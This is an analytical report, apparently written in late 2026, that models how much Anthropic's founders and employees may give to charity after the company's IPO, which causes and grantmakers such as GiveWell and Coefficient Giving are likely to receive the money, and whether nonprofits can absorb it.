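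The first step can't happen before about mid-April 2027, because the stock would need to spend 90 trading days above $124.50. Even on 2 December, one of its best days so far, it closed at $111.78. The rule applies only when the price rises, so if the price halved, the fund would be worth $35 billion and no milestone would allow the board to top it up.

#### Who controls it

Until Anthropic's board approves a separate governance structure, it decides how much the fund pays out and to whom. According to Zinner, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the other three are elected by a general shareholder vote in which the co-founders' special share alone has a majority. The trust has seats for five trustees, who choose their own successors, and one seat was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus.

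People with no financial stake in Anthropic therefore choose most of the board. This partly protects against the company using the fund for marketing, but the directors must also consider shareholders' interests. That would make it harder for them to approve giving away $10 billion of stock in a year when the price is falling.

The board could also sell the fund's shares or transfer them to a third party. In the announcement, Anthropic promised not to use the fund's stock for lobbying or political giving in any country. Token Runner found that the prospectus does not repeat this promise.

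Anthropic said it would publish more about governance and the milestones in the coming months. It has not announced a timetable for payments, a minimum payout or a list of causes.

#### Whether stockholders approved it

In the October announcement, the 5% contribution was "subject to stockholder approval". Eight days later, Anthropic said in its filing that it had contributed the shares. Token Runner found no mention of a vote in the filing and couldn't confirm that one took place.

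I think stockholders probably approved the contribution. Delaware law lets stockholders with enough votes approve a decision in writing without a meeting, and a private company with a few large shareholders could easily do that within a week. It would also be reckless to tell investors in a prospectus that the contribution had happened if it still needed approval. But this is an inference, which Anthropic could easily confirm or correct.

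Besides the $200 million for labour-market work, Canelakes lists company gifts of $150 million for Claude Corps, a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for a donor-advised fund serving Bay Area charities. The three gifts total $400 million, less than 0.6% of the Public Benefit Fund's value at the IPO price. The $50 million did not come from the Public Benefit Fund.

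If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, as a private foundation has to, charities and other recipients would get $3.5 billion a year. The fund could also pay nothing for years without breaking any published rule.

### A model of giving per year

The co-founders and employees have made more definite promises, so it is possible to estimate what they might give. For each group, the calculation is:

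yearly giving = value of holding × share promised × follow-through ÷ years

*Follow-through* is the share of the promised stock that people give away. The years run from spring 2027, when most insiders can sell, until the money reaches working charities. The company match is in addition to employees' gifts. The Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation are not included.

All three cases use the IPO price of $83.

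| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' holding | $138 billion | $138 billion | $138 billion |
| Share promised | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follow-through | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Employees' holding | $232 billion | $232 billion | $232 billion |
| Share promised | 6% | 8.7% | 12% |
| Follow-through | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Match for each dollar from employees | $2.30 | $2.30 | $2.30 |
| Years | 20 | 10 | 5 |
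| **Co-founders give each year** | $1.1 billion | $5.5 billion | $19.9 billion |
| **Employees give each year** | $0.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $5.3 billion |
| **Match each year** | $1.0 billion | $3.7 billion | $12.2 billion |
| **Total each year** | **$2.5 billion** | **$10.8 billion** | **$37.3 billion** |

The holdings are the least uncertain inputs. The co-founders' figure excludes the shares they sold in the IPO. The middle case sets employees' promised share at 8.7%, as TechCrunch's estimate implies. The other two cases allow for an error of roughly a third in either direction.

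The follow-through rates are mostly judgement. The rate is higher for employees because they committed particular shares in advance and lose the match if they back out, though some will leave before their shares vest. The co-founders can cancel their pledge whenever they like. Their 50% rate is a guess, halfway between the views of people who expect them to keep the pledge and people who think such pledges usually fail.

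In the low case, Anthropic employees give away $22 billion over 20 years. That is only a fifth of the $110 billion promised, but it would still make them some of the largest donors in history.

Five years is about as fast as the money could move at the average payout rate of donor-advised funds. Twenty years fits the late start to giving that Transformer describes among earlier technology founders. Collins and colleagues add that the biggest donors prefer intermediaries to direct support, which also tends to slow giving.

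In the middle case, employees and their match provide almost as much as the co-founders, even though the co-founders' pledge gets most of the attention and is five times as large as the employees' pledges before matching. The match makes up most of the difference, and employees' greater follow-through makes up nearly all of the rest.

The middle case comes to $108 billion over ten years, or about 7% of the company. The March 2026 forecast was somewhat higher, at 10% of the company. The high case reaches Ransohoff's $37 billion a year by coincidence, since her figure includes the OpenAI Foundation. To produce that much on their own, Anthropic's people would have to give, within five years, almost everything they have promised.

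### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one assumption at a time to its values in the low and high cases. The share price is the same in all three cases, so its low value is instead the February 2026 price of $25.91 and its high value is the first milestone of the Public Benefit Fund.

| Assumption | Range | Giving each year |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 20 to 5 | $5.4 billion to $21.7 billion |
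| Share price | $25.91 to $124.50 | $3.4 billion to $16.3 billion |
| Co-founders' follow-through | 20% to 90% | $7.5 billion to $15.3 billion |
| Employees' promised share | 6% to 12% | $9.2 billion to $12.9 billion |
| Employees' follow-through | 60% to 95% | $9.5 billion to $11.8 billion |

How quickly the co-founders give matters most. One who gives the whole pledge over 40 years provides less money each year than one who gives half of it within ten. Over the next decade, a sincere donor who waits can leave charities with as little money as an insincere one, though public discussion has concentrated on whether the co-founders are sincere.

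The share price comes second, though it could easily have come first, because doubling it from $83 would raise yearly giving exactly as much as doubling the speed at which people give.

A fall in the share price would change these estimates just as much. If the price halved to $41.50, the middle case would drop to $5.4 billion a year. At $25.91, the three cases would be $0.8 billion, $3.4 billion and $11.7 billion. A fall that far is plausible, since the shares traded at that price only ten months ago.

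The model slightly understates the effect of a fall in the share price because it changes only the price. Some employees would probably give less after losing two-thirds of their wealth, and others would keep their shares, hoping for a recovery. The low values in the table would then occur together. But a charity that has already sold its shares is safe from a later fall.

Assuming a constant share price may also understate the benefit of waiting. If the price rose by 10% a year, people who gave later would give more dollars, though charities would have to do without the money in the meantime.

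### Compared with today's giving

The table helps show how large these amounts are by comparing the three cases at the IPO price with Ransohoff's round figures for yearly budgets.

| | Yearly amount | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | about $0.5 billion | 5 times | 22 times | 75 times |
| Coefficient Giving | about $1 billion | 2.5 times | 11 times | 37 times |
| Gates Foundation | about $9 billion | 0.3 times | 1.2 times | 4 times |
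| All US giving in 2025 | $617 billion | 0.4% | 1.8% | 6% |

(Coefficient Giving's budget may be lower. Ransohoff also counts $50 billion as 67 times its yearly spending, which works out at about $750 million.)

Even the middle case would be a modest change for American charity as a whole, but it could greatly increase funding for the causes that effective altruists support. If just a fifth of that money went to those causes, they would gain about $2.2 billion a year, which is more than GiveWell and Coefficient Giving spend together.

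Even the low case at February's share price, $0.8 billion a year, is nearly as large as Coefficient Giving's current budget. The total would be smaller than that only if Anthropic's value collapsed, or if both the co-founders and most of the employees broke their promises.

### The first years

The model spreads giving evenly over time, but actual giving will start slowly. Most of the stock can't be transferred until spring 2027, so for the next few months charities can expect mainly cash gifts and grants funded by shares sold earlier.

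Employees could then give quite quickly. Their pledges and the match are worth about $67 billion at the IPO price. If half of the pledged shares have vested by the summer of 2027 and employees transfer them all, donor-advised funds would receive about $33 billion, including the match. At the national payout rate, the funds would grant around $8 billion of that over the following year, mostly in 2028.

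That is more than the middle-case estimate for employees in an average year, because funds pay out the most dollars when their balances are largest. Reaching that amount would require people with demanding jobs and no experience of giving away millions to choose charities as fast as the average American donor. If they took twice as long, the first year's grants would be closer to $4 billion.

The co-founders will probably give more slowly, partly because their lock-up lasts longer. They also have much more money to give away. In the middle case, each would have to find good uses for nearly $800 million a year while helping to run the company.

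## Which causes and grantmakers are likely to receive the money

Anthropic's donors will probably give the most to AI safety and global health, with smaller amounts for animal welfare and biosecurity. Many will leave the choice of charities to a few grantmakers with roots in effective altruism, mainly Coefficient Giving and GiveWell. There is little evidence for these predictions, because Anthropic has not published a breakdown of employees' gifts by cause and nobody seems to have surveyed employees about what they plan to fund.

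### What donors have said and done

The co-founders have said very little about which causes they will fund. As students, Kaplan and Dario Amodei discussed how to find the most effective charities, but people who ask that question can settle on bed nets as easily as on AI research. Trump Accounts are the only recipient anyone has named for a co-founder's coming gift.

Karnofsky wrote that his colleagues "could" be a major source of money for nonprofits that might review AI companies' safety claims. He knows many of these people, so his opinion is worth more than an outsider's, but he described only a possibility and was not discussing employees' giving in general.

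Employees have already given a lot of stock, but most of it probably went into donor-advised funds, so outsiders can't trace it to particular causes.

One adviser who specialises in global health wrote in 2026 that people at leading AI companies had begun sending large gifts for that cause through him, and that he was helping to place at least $10 million over several years. This is one of the few public signs of actual giving, and the money is going to a cause unrelated to AI. However, donors who care most about AI safety would have gone elsewhere.

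Few gifts to animal welfare are known, but conversations are under way. The Information reported that philanthropies were talking to potential donors at AI companies and suggested that wild animals could benefit. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that he had connected with a couple of Anthropic employees. He expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy, much of it from midsize donors.

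### Forecasts of the split

The most detailed forecast is a few lines in *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong. The guess is that 17% of the founders' stock and 14% of the staff's will go to good AI safety work. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their stock, and the forecast assumes that staff have promised 65% of theirs. On these figures, a little over a fifth of each group's promised stock would go to good AI safety work.

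That fraction accounts for the possibility that some donors will break their promises, some will prefer other causes, and some will fund AI safety work that the author considers useless. So it doesn't mean that four-fifths of the money will go to global health or animals.

The 65% is also much too high, because TechCrunch's figures imply that employees have pledged about 9% of their stock, or less than 30% even with the company's match. At the IPO price, the promises known today are worth about $112 billion from the co-founders and $67 billion from employees and the match. If the same one-fifth went to good AI safety work, that work would receive roughly $38 billion. The author estimates total AI safety philanthropy in 2026 at about $1.6 billion, so $38 billion would pay for nearly 24 years at that rate. But the author calls the percentages "quick guesses" and asks readers not to defer to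 them.

Arguments about what the donors should fund are also a weak guide to what they will fund. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic if employees spent the money on improving their own industry, which they understand better than anyone. His argument favors AI safety. Kat Rosqueta, who directs a philanthropy center at the University of Pennsylvania, said that people who have worked hard in one corner of tech have had little time to learn about other problems. They might therefore stay with AI, or let a global health specialist choose for them.

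Employees who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have an obvious reason to fund AI safety first. The same belief can favor global health. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) argues that if AI goes well, the world may become so much richer that poor countries need less aid later, which is a reason to spend aid money now. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) explains effective altruists' interest in both causes by their measurable impact. Bed nets fit this explanation, but nobody can measure how much a grant has reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a donor who insists on measurement will tend towards global health.

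### Whether newer employees share the first hires' views

Anthropic's first employees are a poor guide to the rest. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of them came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. Even if all of the first hundred were effective altruists, they would make up only 2% of today's workforce.

A company that hires thousands of engineers, lawyers and salespeople in two years can't recruit them all from one small movement. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Recent hires also took a much smaller risk than people who joined in 2021, because they knew the shares were valuable.

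Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates about putting the company's mission ahead of its share price. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up AI for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Two former employees said interviewers did not ask this in earlier years.

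The interview may keep out some people who care only about money, but candidates can work out which answer the interviewer wants, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. A new hire may also worry about AI safety without being an effective altruist, and may give to their old university.

Attendance at effective altruism events gives a similar impression. Nearly 30 employees registered for the San Francisco conference in early 2026, about half a percent of today's staff.

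The typical Anthropic employee therefore probably has weak ties to effective altruism, or none, but the employees who direct most of the money may have stronger ones. Those who joined by 2024 own about two-thirds of the stock that employees have pledged, and because their donation match is more generous, they would direct nearly 80% of the pledged stock and matching funds combined.

Suppose employees and the match provide $5.3 billion a year, as in the middle case of the earlier model. Suppose half of the early hires' money and a tenth of the later hires' money goes to causes linked to effective altruism. Those causes would get $2.2 billion a year. If the later hires gave them nothing, that amount would fall by only about $0.1 billion. If instead the early hires gave them a quarter of their money rather than half, it would fall to $1.2 billion.

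The percentages are invented, but they illustrate that the views of the early hires matter far more than those of the thousands hired later. The early hires who get the better match include many people who joined after the first hundred, and there is little public evidence about their views.

### How a grantmaker comes between donor and charity

An employee with $5 million in a donor-advised fund can pick charities themselves. They can also recommend a single grant to GiveWell or one of Coefficient Giving's funds, whose staff study possible recipients and divide up the money. Other advisers provide a list of recommended groups and leave the final decision to the donor.

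Delegating appeals to people with demanding jobs, especially if they get many requests for money. Employees at leading AI companies told the global health adviser that they each receive up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers.

#### Coefficient Giving and its outside donors

Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, began as a way for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna to give away his Facebook fortune through Good Ventures. When it changed its name, it also divided its work into funds that other donors can join, each for a particular area such as AI safety, global health or farm animals.

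Coefficient Giving's website invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Many Anthropic employees could easily reach that amount. On the old matching terms, an employee needs to give $62,500 of shares to reach $250,000, because the company adds $187,500. On the new terms, the employee needs to give $125,000.

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, its highest total so far, according to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). More than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as the year before. The rest, around four-fifths of the total, came from Good Ventures, which is funded by one couple. To work with new donors, Coefficient Giving expanded its partnerships team from two people to ten.

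#### The Moskovitz and Tuna stake

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and attended its board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He and Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The Times valued the stake at billions of dollars. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

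The estimates of employees' and co-founders' giving leave out the shares that a nonprofit already owns. This money may be some of the most certain, because it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a pledge. Since the nonprofit is secret, outsiders can't tell whether Coefficient Giving will advise on how to spend the money.

The LessWrong forecast puts AI safety donors' share of the stock held by outside investors at 5%, which would be about 3.3% of the company, or $50 billion at the IPO valuation. That would include the holdings of Jaan Tallinn and others, as well as the couple's former stake. The 5% is another quick guess, and $50 billion could easily be far too high.

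Moskovitz is uneasy about where the money came from. He told the newspaper that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. If he still has a say over the nonprofit's grants, some of the gains from Anthropic's stock could go to people who also want it to slow down.

#### GiveWell and the $1 billion

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. The larger commitment nearly doubles the total it had previously committed to them over a decade.

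Coefficient Giving calls this a one-off surge. It expects more money from Good Ventures and other donors in the next few years, so it wants to fund the best programmes now, while they are short of money, and give them time to grow. Anthropic's shares are presumably among the "extremely volatile assets" behind this expectation. If so, charities are already receiving money partly because Coefficient Giving expects Anthropic's employees to donate later.

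The forecast could be wrong. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the future money as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that which goes to global health. If each were half as large as expected, the total would be an eighth of the forecast. Coefficient Giving thinks the total is as likely to be much larger than it expects as it is to be little or nothing.

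With more money, grantmakers also fund less effective programmes, because they try to fund the best ones first. Coefficient Giving used to require a health grant to save a year of healthy life for about $50, but it now accepts $100. At the new limit, $100 million would buy at least one million healthy years, compared with at least two million at the old one.

GiveWell measures cost-effectiveness on its own scale, which it originally based on the value of giving cash to poor households. In early 2026, it lowered its minimum for grants from 8 times that benchmark to 6 times. Coefficient Giving's new minimum is equivalent to about 4.5 times. A dollar spent at GiveWell's minimum therefore did about a third more good than one spent at Coefficient Giving's, which was the main reason for sending so much of the new money to GiveWell.

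Under this method, if Anthropic employees gave GiveWell another $100 million, GiveWell would have to lower its minimum further, and Coefficient Giving might respond by giving it less and spending more on, say, medical research. Part of the employees' gift would then in effect fund a programme they had never heard of, although they would think they had paid for malaria nets. They may not mind if they trust Coefficient Giving's judgement.

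#### Longview and the personal advisers

Transformer names Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as alternatives for people who want to give large sums to AI safety. All three offer advice and funds similar to Coefficient Giving's. The global health adviser says people at Anthropic and OpenAI already recommend Longview to each other, along with GiveWell, Coefficient Giving, EA Funds, Founders Pledge and Regeneration Group.

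Smaller firms offer more personal service. The adviser, who runs one, argues that donors need more of them to hear a wider range of views. He has an obvious interest in saying so, though he also recommends his larger competitors.

None of this shows how much Anthropic money each adviser handles. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have the advantage of size and published research, while Longview may appeal to a donor who wants to fund AI safety but doesn't want to join the field's largest funder.

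### What $100 million would change

The effect of a gift depends heavily on how much the cause already receives. The table compares $100 million with several current budgets and one very large grant.

| Current funding | Amount | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's grants in 2025 | $418 million | 24% |
| GiveWell's grants in 2026 (expected) | about $1 billion | 10% |
| Bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (one grant) | $276 million | 36% |
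| Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants in 2025 | $157 million | 64% |
| All AI safety philanthropy in 2026 (a rough guess) | $1.6 billion | 6% |

According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell had committed over $400 million for the year by July and is preparing to give several billion dollars a year in future. Estimates of Coefficient Giving's budget at $1 billion or less are out of date, since it has committed $1 billion to GiveWell alone.

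#### Malaria prevention

The Against Malaria Foundation pays for insecticide-treated nets. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together gave it $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where malaria is a leading cause of death among young children. Coefficient Giving provided $212 million of that, its largest grant ever. Another $100 million would pay for a campaign a little over a third as large.

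Most of the other health grants that Coefficient Giving describes are far smaller. It gave $10.2 million to Fortify Health, which adds iron to wheat flour in India. GiveWell expects the programme to reach about 30 million people a year at $0.17 each, so the grant covers roughly two years. An Anthropic employee on the old matching terms could fund a grant of this size by giving $2.6 million of shares.

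#### Cash transfers

GiveDirectly sends cash by mobile phone and lets each household decide how to spend it. At $1,000 per household, $100 million would reach somewhat fewer than 100,000 households after costs.

GiveWell has long judged that its top health charities do more good per dollar than cash transfers, but in 2024 it raised its cost-effectiveness estimate for GiveDirectly's main programme to three or four times the original benchmark. That is below GiveWell's minimum of 6, but not far below the 4.5 that Coefficient Giving now accepts. If a large amount of new money pushes these minimums down again, cash transfers could become one of its main recipients.

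#### Farmed and wild animals

Coefficient Giving estimates that its work has improved the lives of more than three billion farmed animals, mostly by persuading companies to set better standards for their suppliers. It projects that the reforms so far will help another 10 billion over the next decade, if companies keep to them. An effective altruist might support a group like the Shrimp Welfare Project, which helps producers stun shrimp before slaughter, but most rich donors would overlook it.

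Charities for farmed animals probably spend a few hundred million dollars a year worldwide, so another $100 million would be a large increase. Work on wild animals receives much less. The Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research into how wild animals fare and what might improve their lives, has had a budget of only a few million dollars a year. $100 million would be more than a decade of its income, and even an employee with an ordinary Anthropic fortune could become its biggest donor.

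#### AI safety

Coefficient Giving more than tripled its grants for technical AI safety, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. It made over 200 grants, so the average was less than $800,000.

One recipient is MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety research. It began as a student side project and received its first $250,000 from Coefficient Giving in 2019. It now trains about 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80% of its former participants work in AI safety and security.

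The estimate of $1.6 billion for all AI safety philanthropy in 2026 includes about $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving. The $1.2 billion figure may be too high, because Coefficient Giving gave just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, and Berger warned in March that its AI grants might not rise dramatically this year. If the true total is lower, money from Anthropic employees would change the field even more.

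Transformer doubts that groups campaigning to stop AI development, such as PauseAI, will get much from people who earned their money at an AI company. It expects more of the money to go to groups that test AI models or study how to make them safer.

#### Biosecurity

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity staff want to prepare for the worst pandemics, including engineered ones. They are working on reusable respirators, buildings that limit the spread of disease, systems that detect unknown pathogens, and faster development of treatments and vaccines.

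Jeff Kaufman, who directs SecureBio's detection work, started the December 2025 debate about giving early. He expected his own donations to do more good if he made them before the new money arrived.

Donors could spend large sums on biosecurity equipment fairly simply. For example, $100 million would buy five million reusable respirators at $20 each, though someone would have to store them and distribute them in an emergency. Biosecurity may also appeal to AI staff because AI companies worry that their models could help someone make a biological weapon.

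### If a few advisers steer most of the money

If the LessWrong estimate is right, Coefficient Giving provides about three-quarters of all AI safety philanthropy. In October 2025 its staff published *AI safety and security need more funders*, asking new donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Transformer points out that this works only if Anthropic's employees don't leave their funding decisions to Coefficient Giving.

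A thousand donors who follow the same adviser add money to a field but very little independent judgement, and they all miss any good group the adviser overlooks. Advisers also tend to share ideas about what makes a good charity, so employees who consult GiveWell, Longview and Coefficient Giving separately may end up with similar lists of charities. Wenar thinks such advisers are less well informed than they believe.

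But a busy engineer choosing charities alone could do much worse than an established fund. Few people outside the field would have noticed MATS in 2019, and a full-time grantmaker can visit a charity, check its figures and turn it down. Giving through such a fund is probably a sensible start for someone with no experience. The danger grows if most large donors still give this way ten years later.

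Small charities have more reason to object. The global health adviser tells them to stop emailing AI employees and instead win the approval of evaluators those employees already trust. A fundraiser replied that this protects existing gatekeepers, and that her own cold emails had brought in donations. Donors are entitled to ignore such emails, but if they do, charities that the main evaluators have rejected or never examined will find it very hard to reach them.

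Berger said in July that he does not expect his organization, Coefficient Giving, to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". In September, it invited proposals for new funds, each with one manager responsible for solving a particular problem. It offers up to $10 million to plan a fund and $10 million to $50 million or more to launch one. It favors funds that could eventually spend at least $100 million from other donors.

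The programme could give Anthropic's employees more managers to choose from, though Coefficient Giving will pick which ones get started. It also covers only global health and wellbeing, where the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and others already spend large sums. Donors to AI safety have far fewer alternatives.

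## Whether nonprofits can spend the money well

Global health charities can probably use billions of dollars more a year and still do a lot of good, though each extra dollar will achieve less than the one before. AI safety and animal welfare groups are smaller, so they would have more trouble using a sudden increase. Many charities are expanding because they expect money that depends on Anthropic's share price. Some made similar plans in 2022 based on funding they expected from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and lost that funding within days when FTX collapsed.

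### Room for more funding

A charity has *room for more funding* if it can spend extra money on work about as good as its current work. A group that distributes bed nets runs out of room once it has covered every district it can reach, and its next million dollars pays for work in places that are harder to serve or for a weaker programme.

Staff are often a tighter limit than money, because a charity that doubles its budget has to find managers and local partners before it can help anybody new. According to research cited on a podcast with Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly, produced by the health software company Dimagi, 50% to 90% of programmes lose a substantial part of their impact as they grow. Pilots often have the keenest staff and a convenient location, which a national programme can't count on.

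GiveWell already receives money faster than it can grant it. In 2025 it raised $616 million and directed $427 million to programmes (GiveWell, 2026). Some of that gap is probably due to timing, since researchers need months to investigate a large grant.

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment for 2026 has run into the same delay. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reported on 30 November that Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommendations so far that year, for about $373 million. That is a little over a third of the commitment, with a month left. This isn't a failure, since Coefficient Giving only raised the figure to $1 billion in July, but it shows that a funder can promise that much money much faster than researchers can find good uses for it.

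In the same announcement, Coefficient Giving added $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. If it spreads the malaria money evenly, it will provide $2.5 billion of this in 2027. In July, it had called its increase a one-off surge.

### What GiveWell's thresholds show

GiveWell's benchmark is the value of giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day. GiveWell (2026) counts only the increase in the recipients' consumption and leaves out effects on their health or the local economy. One unit of value is a doubling of one such person's consumption for a year. At the benchmark, a dollar produces about 0.003 units, so one unit costs roughly $333.

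A programme rated at 8 times the benchmark produces a unit for an eighth of that price. The table shows the same calculation for the other ratings.

| | Multiple of the benchmark | Cost of one unit | Units from $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's average grant in 2025 | 16 | $21 | 48,000 |
| GiveWell's minimum in 2025 | 8 | $42 | 24,000 |
| GiveWell's minimum since early 2026 | 6 | $56 | 18,000 |
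| Coefficient Giving's minimum since July 2026 | about 4.5 | $74 | 13,500 |
| GiveDirectly's main cash programme | 3 to 4 | $83 to $111 | 9,000 to 12,000 |
| Benchmark | 1 | $333 | 3,000 |

For new donors, GiveWell's minimum rating for funding is a better guide than the average. GiveWell tries to fund every programme it finds above that minimum, so the programmes rated at 16 should mostly get their money anyway. An extra dollar therefore pays for a programme rated close to the minimum.

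GiveWell estimates that lowering its minimum may add about $90 million in grants this year. If those grants are on average 7 times as cost-effective as the benchmark, they will do only as much good as $39 million spent at the 2025 average.

GiveWell calls its estimates "extremely rough", and a programme rated at 6 may well be better than one rated at 8. The minimum depends on how much money GiveWell expects to have, so a lower minimum does not mean that the best programmes have got worse. Coefficient Giving points out that its new threshold returns to the level it used in 2022 and 2023.

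Cash transfers should keep returns from falling much further. GiveWell wrote some years ago that cash transfers could absorb so much money that GiveWell was unlikely to fund anything less cost-effective. According to GiveDirectly's *What happens to your donation?*, 150 million people live in extreme poverty in the seven countries where it works. Assuming five people per household, giving each household $1,000 once would cost about $34 billion, including delivery. At the middle-case forecast of $10.8 billion a year, Anthropic's donors would need just over three years to pay for that, even if every dollar went to cash.

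The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, is more optimistic about larger sums. Its paper *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively* points donors to organisations that already run very large programmes. GiveWell is starting its malaria expansion this way, through the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes. The money will go to a few of the worst-affected countries, and only to programmes that meet GiveWell's threshold.

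That should let GiveWell spend far more without building its own delivery network. But governments might respond by spending less of their own money on malaria, and the new dollars would in effect pay for whatever they bought instead.

### AI safety and animal welfare

AI safety has no equivalent of the cash benchmark, so nobody can say how far returns have fallen. It also has few people who assess grants. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving has suggested that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this seriously. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving had three investigators handling more than $140 million a year of technical AI safety grants.

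Coefficient Giving's staff say that a shortage of reviewers, not of good projects, limited their grantmaking. When the technical team tripled in size, its grants grew almost as fast, and Hazell judged that their quality stayed about the same. But Coefficient Giving was assessing its own work, and research grants can take years to show results.

Luke Muehlhauser, also at Coefficient Giving, expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, granting another $1 billion a year would take 10 to 33 more grantmakers, which seems achievable. But Coefficient Giving's technical grants averaged under $800,000 in 2025, so someone directing $100 million a year in grants of that size would have to approve one every two working days.

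Animal advocates disagree about how much money their field can use well. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that most of the value of farm animal work comes from the first $20 million to $40 million a year. Another, who funds such work, replied that a movement with about $250 million a year could hardly have run out of good ideas when climate groups spend $10 billion. That comparison is weak, because climate groups may waste much of their money. Neither side has estimates as detailed as GiveWell's, so a donor can't easily settle the question.

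### Jeff Kaufman's case for giving early

Jeff Kaufman, a biosecurity researcher, usually gives away half of his income. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), he explained why he was thinking of giving some of his savings as well. He expected Anthropic's employees to give billions of dollars to causes he supports, and thought those causes might then lack capacity rather than money.

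His example is a charity that will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give all of it this year or half each year.

| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Give it all now | $1.2 million | $10 million |
| Split it evenly | $1.1 million | $10.1 million |

The only difference is when the second $100,000 arrives. It raises the charity's budget by 9% if it arrives this year, or by 1% if it arrives next year. If each 1% increase does about the same amount of good, the money does roughly nine times as much good this year.

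The argument for giving early depends on charities getting less benefit from each extra dollar as their funding grows. If a charity can use $10 million next year as well as it uses $1 million today, a $100,000 gift does the same good in either year, even though it is 10% of the charity's funding today and 1% next year. Kaufman had reasons to doubt that charities can absorb new money so easily. He had found in his own work that programmes take time to grow, and an early gift can pay for the hiring that makes later gifts useful. He also regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, before Coefficient Giving began to fund it.

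He warned that Anthropic could fail, the listing could take a long time, or the employees could prefer other causes. Someone who spent their savings expecting new money could not get them back if it never came.

A year later, Kaufman looks right about the direction. Anthropic went public in November 2026, earlier than the median forecast of June 2027 on the site he cited. GiveWell's grants are rising from $427 million towards $1 billion. This rise came from Coefficient Giving, partly because it applied much the same reasoning as Kaufman to a far larger budget. Anthropic employees did not cause it directly, since most of them have not given yet.

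But the value of an extra dollar has fallen much less than in Kaufman's example. Going by GiveWell's minimum, an extra dollar did about a third more good in 2025 than in 2026, rather than nine times as much. Coefficient Giving's own health threshold halved. GiveWell's returns fall slowly because it can choose among many large programmes. A small charity with one promising project could be closer to Kaufman's case.

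The rising share price gave Anthropic's employees another reason to wait. Stock worth $100,000 in the February tender offer was worth about $355,000 on 4 December. Giving that larger sum to GiveWell would do about 2.7 times as much good as giving $100,000 at the start of the year, even after the fall in GiveWell's threshold. In Kaufman's example, giving early would still be better, because $355,000 adds only 3.6% to a budget of $10 million. The employees who waited also risked a fall in the price, so the result is a poor guide to what they should do next.

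The shortage he described has not ended everywhere. After Ransohoff's forecast appeared in May, someone who had spoken to about six founders of global wellbeing charities reported on the Forum that all of them were struggling for money and none had mentioned interest from Anthropic's staff. This is a small sample, but an early gift still seems valuable to groups like these.

### How charities are preparing

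GiveDirectly wants to be able to deliver $5 billion a year by 2028, more than twenty times its recent annual income. It raised $463 million over its last two reported years. GiveDirectly says that it is limited by funding and ready to use more. That is believable for the next few hundred million dollars, but it has never operated near the scale it is planning for.

One practical obstacle is that recipients need a phone to receive the money. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly offers phones for about $15, usually deducted from the first payment, and has secured investment this year to build a larger supply chain. At $5 billion a year, GiveDirectly would pay more than four million households. If half of them needed a phone, it would have to supply over two million a year, at a cost of about $33 million.

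The cost is small, but a phone needs a signal, and GiveDirectly notes that more than a third of adults in Central Africa have no mobile network coverage. GiveDirectly can send agents to remote villages with cash, but it can't build the networks.

Allardice told Dimagi about a dinner with roughly half a dozen newly rich donors from the AI world, where he asked them how they would divide $100 between making GiveDirectly's programmes more effective, raising more money and increasing its capacity to handle more money. All of them would have spent $80 on capacity. They were hardly neutral, because people in that circle are convinced that the money is coming, but they are also the people who would give it.

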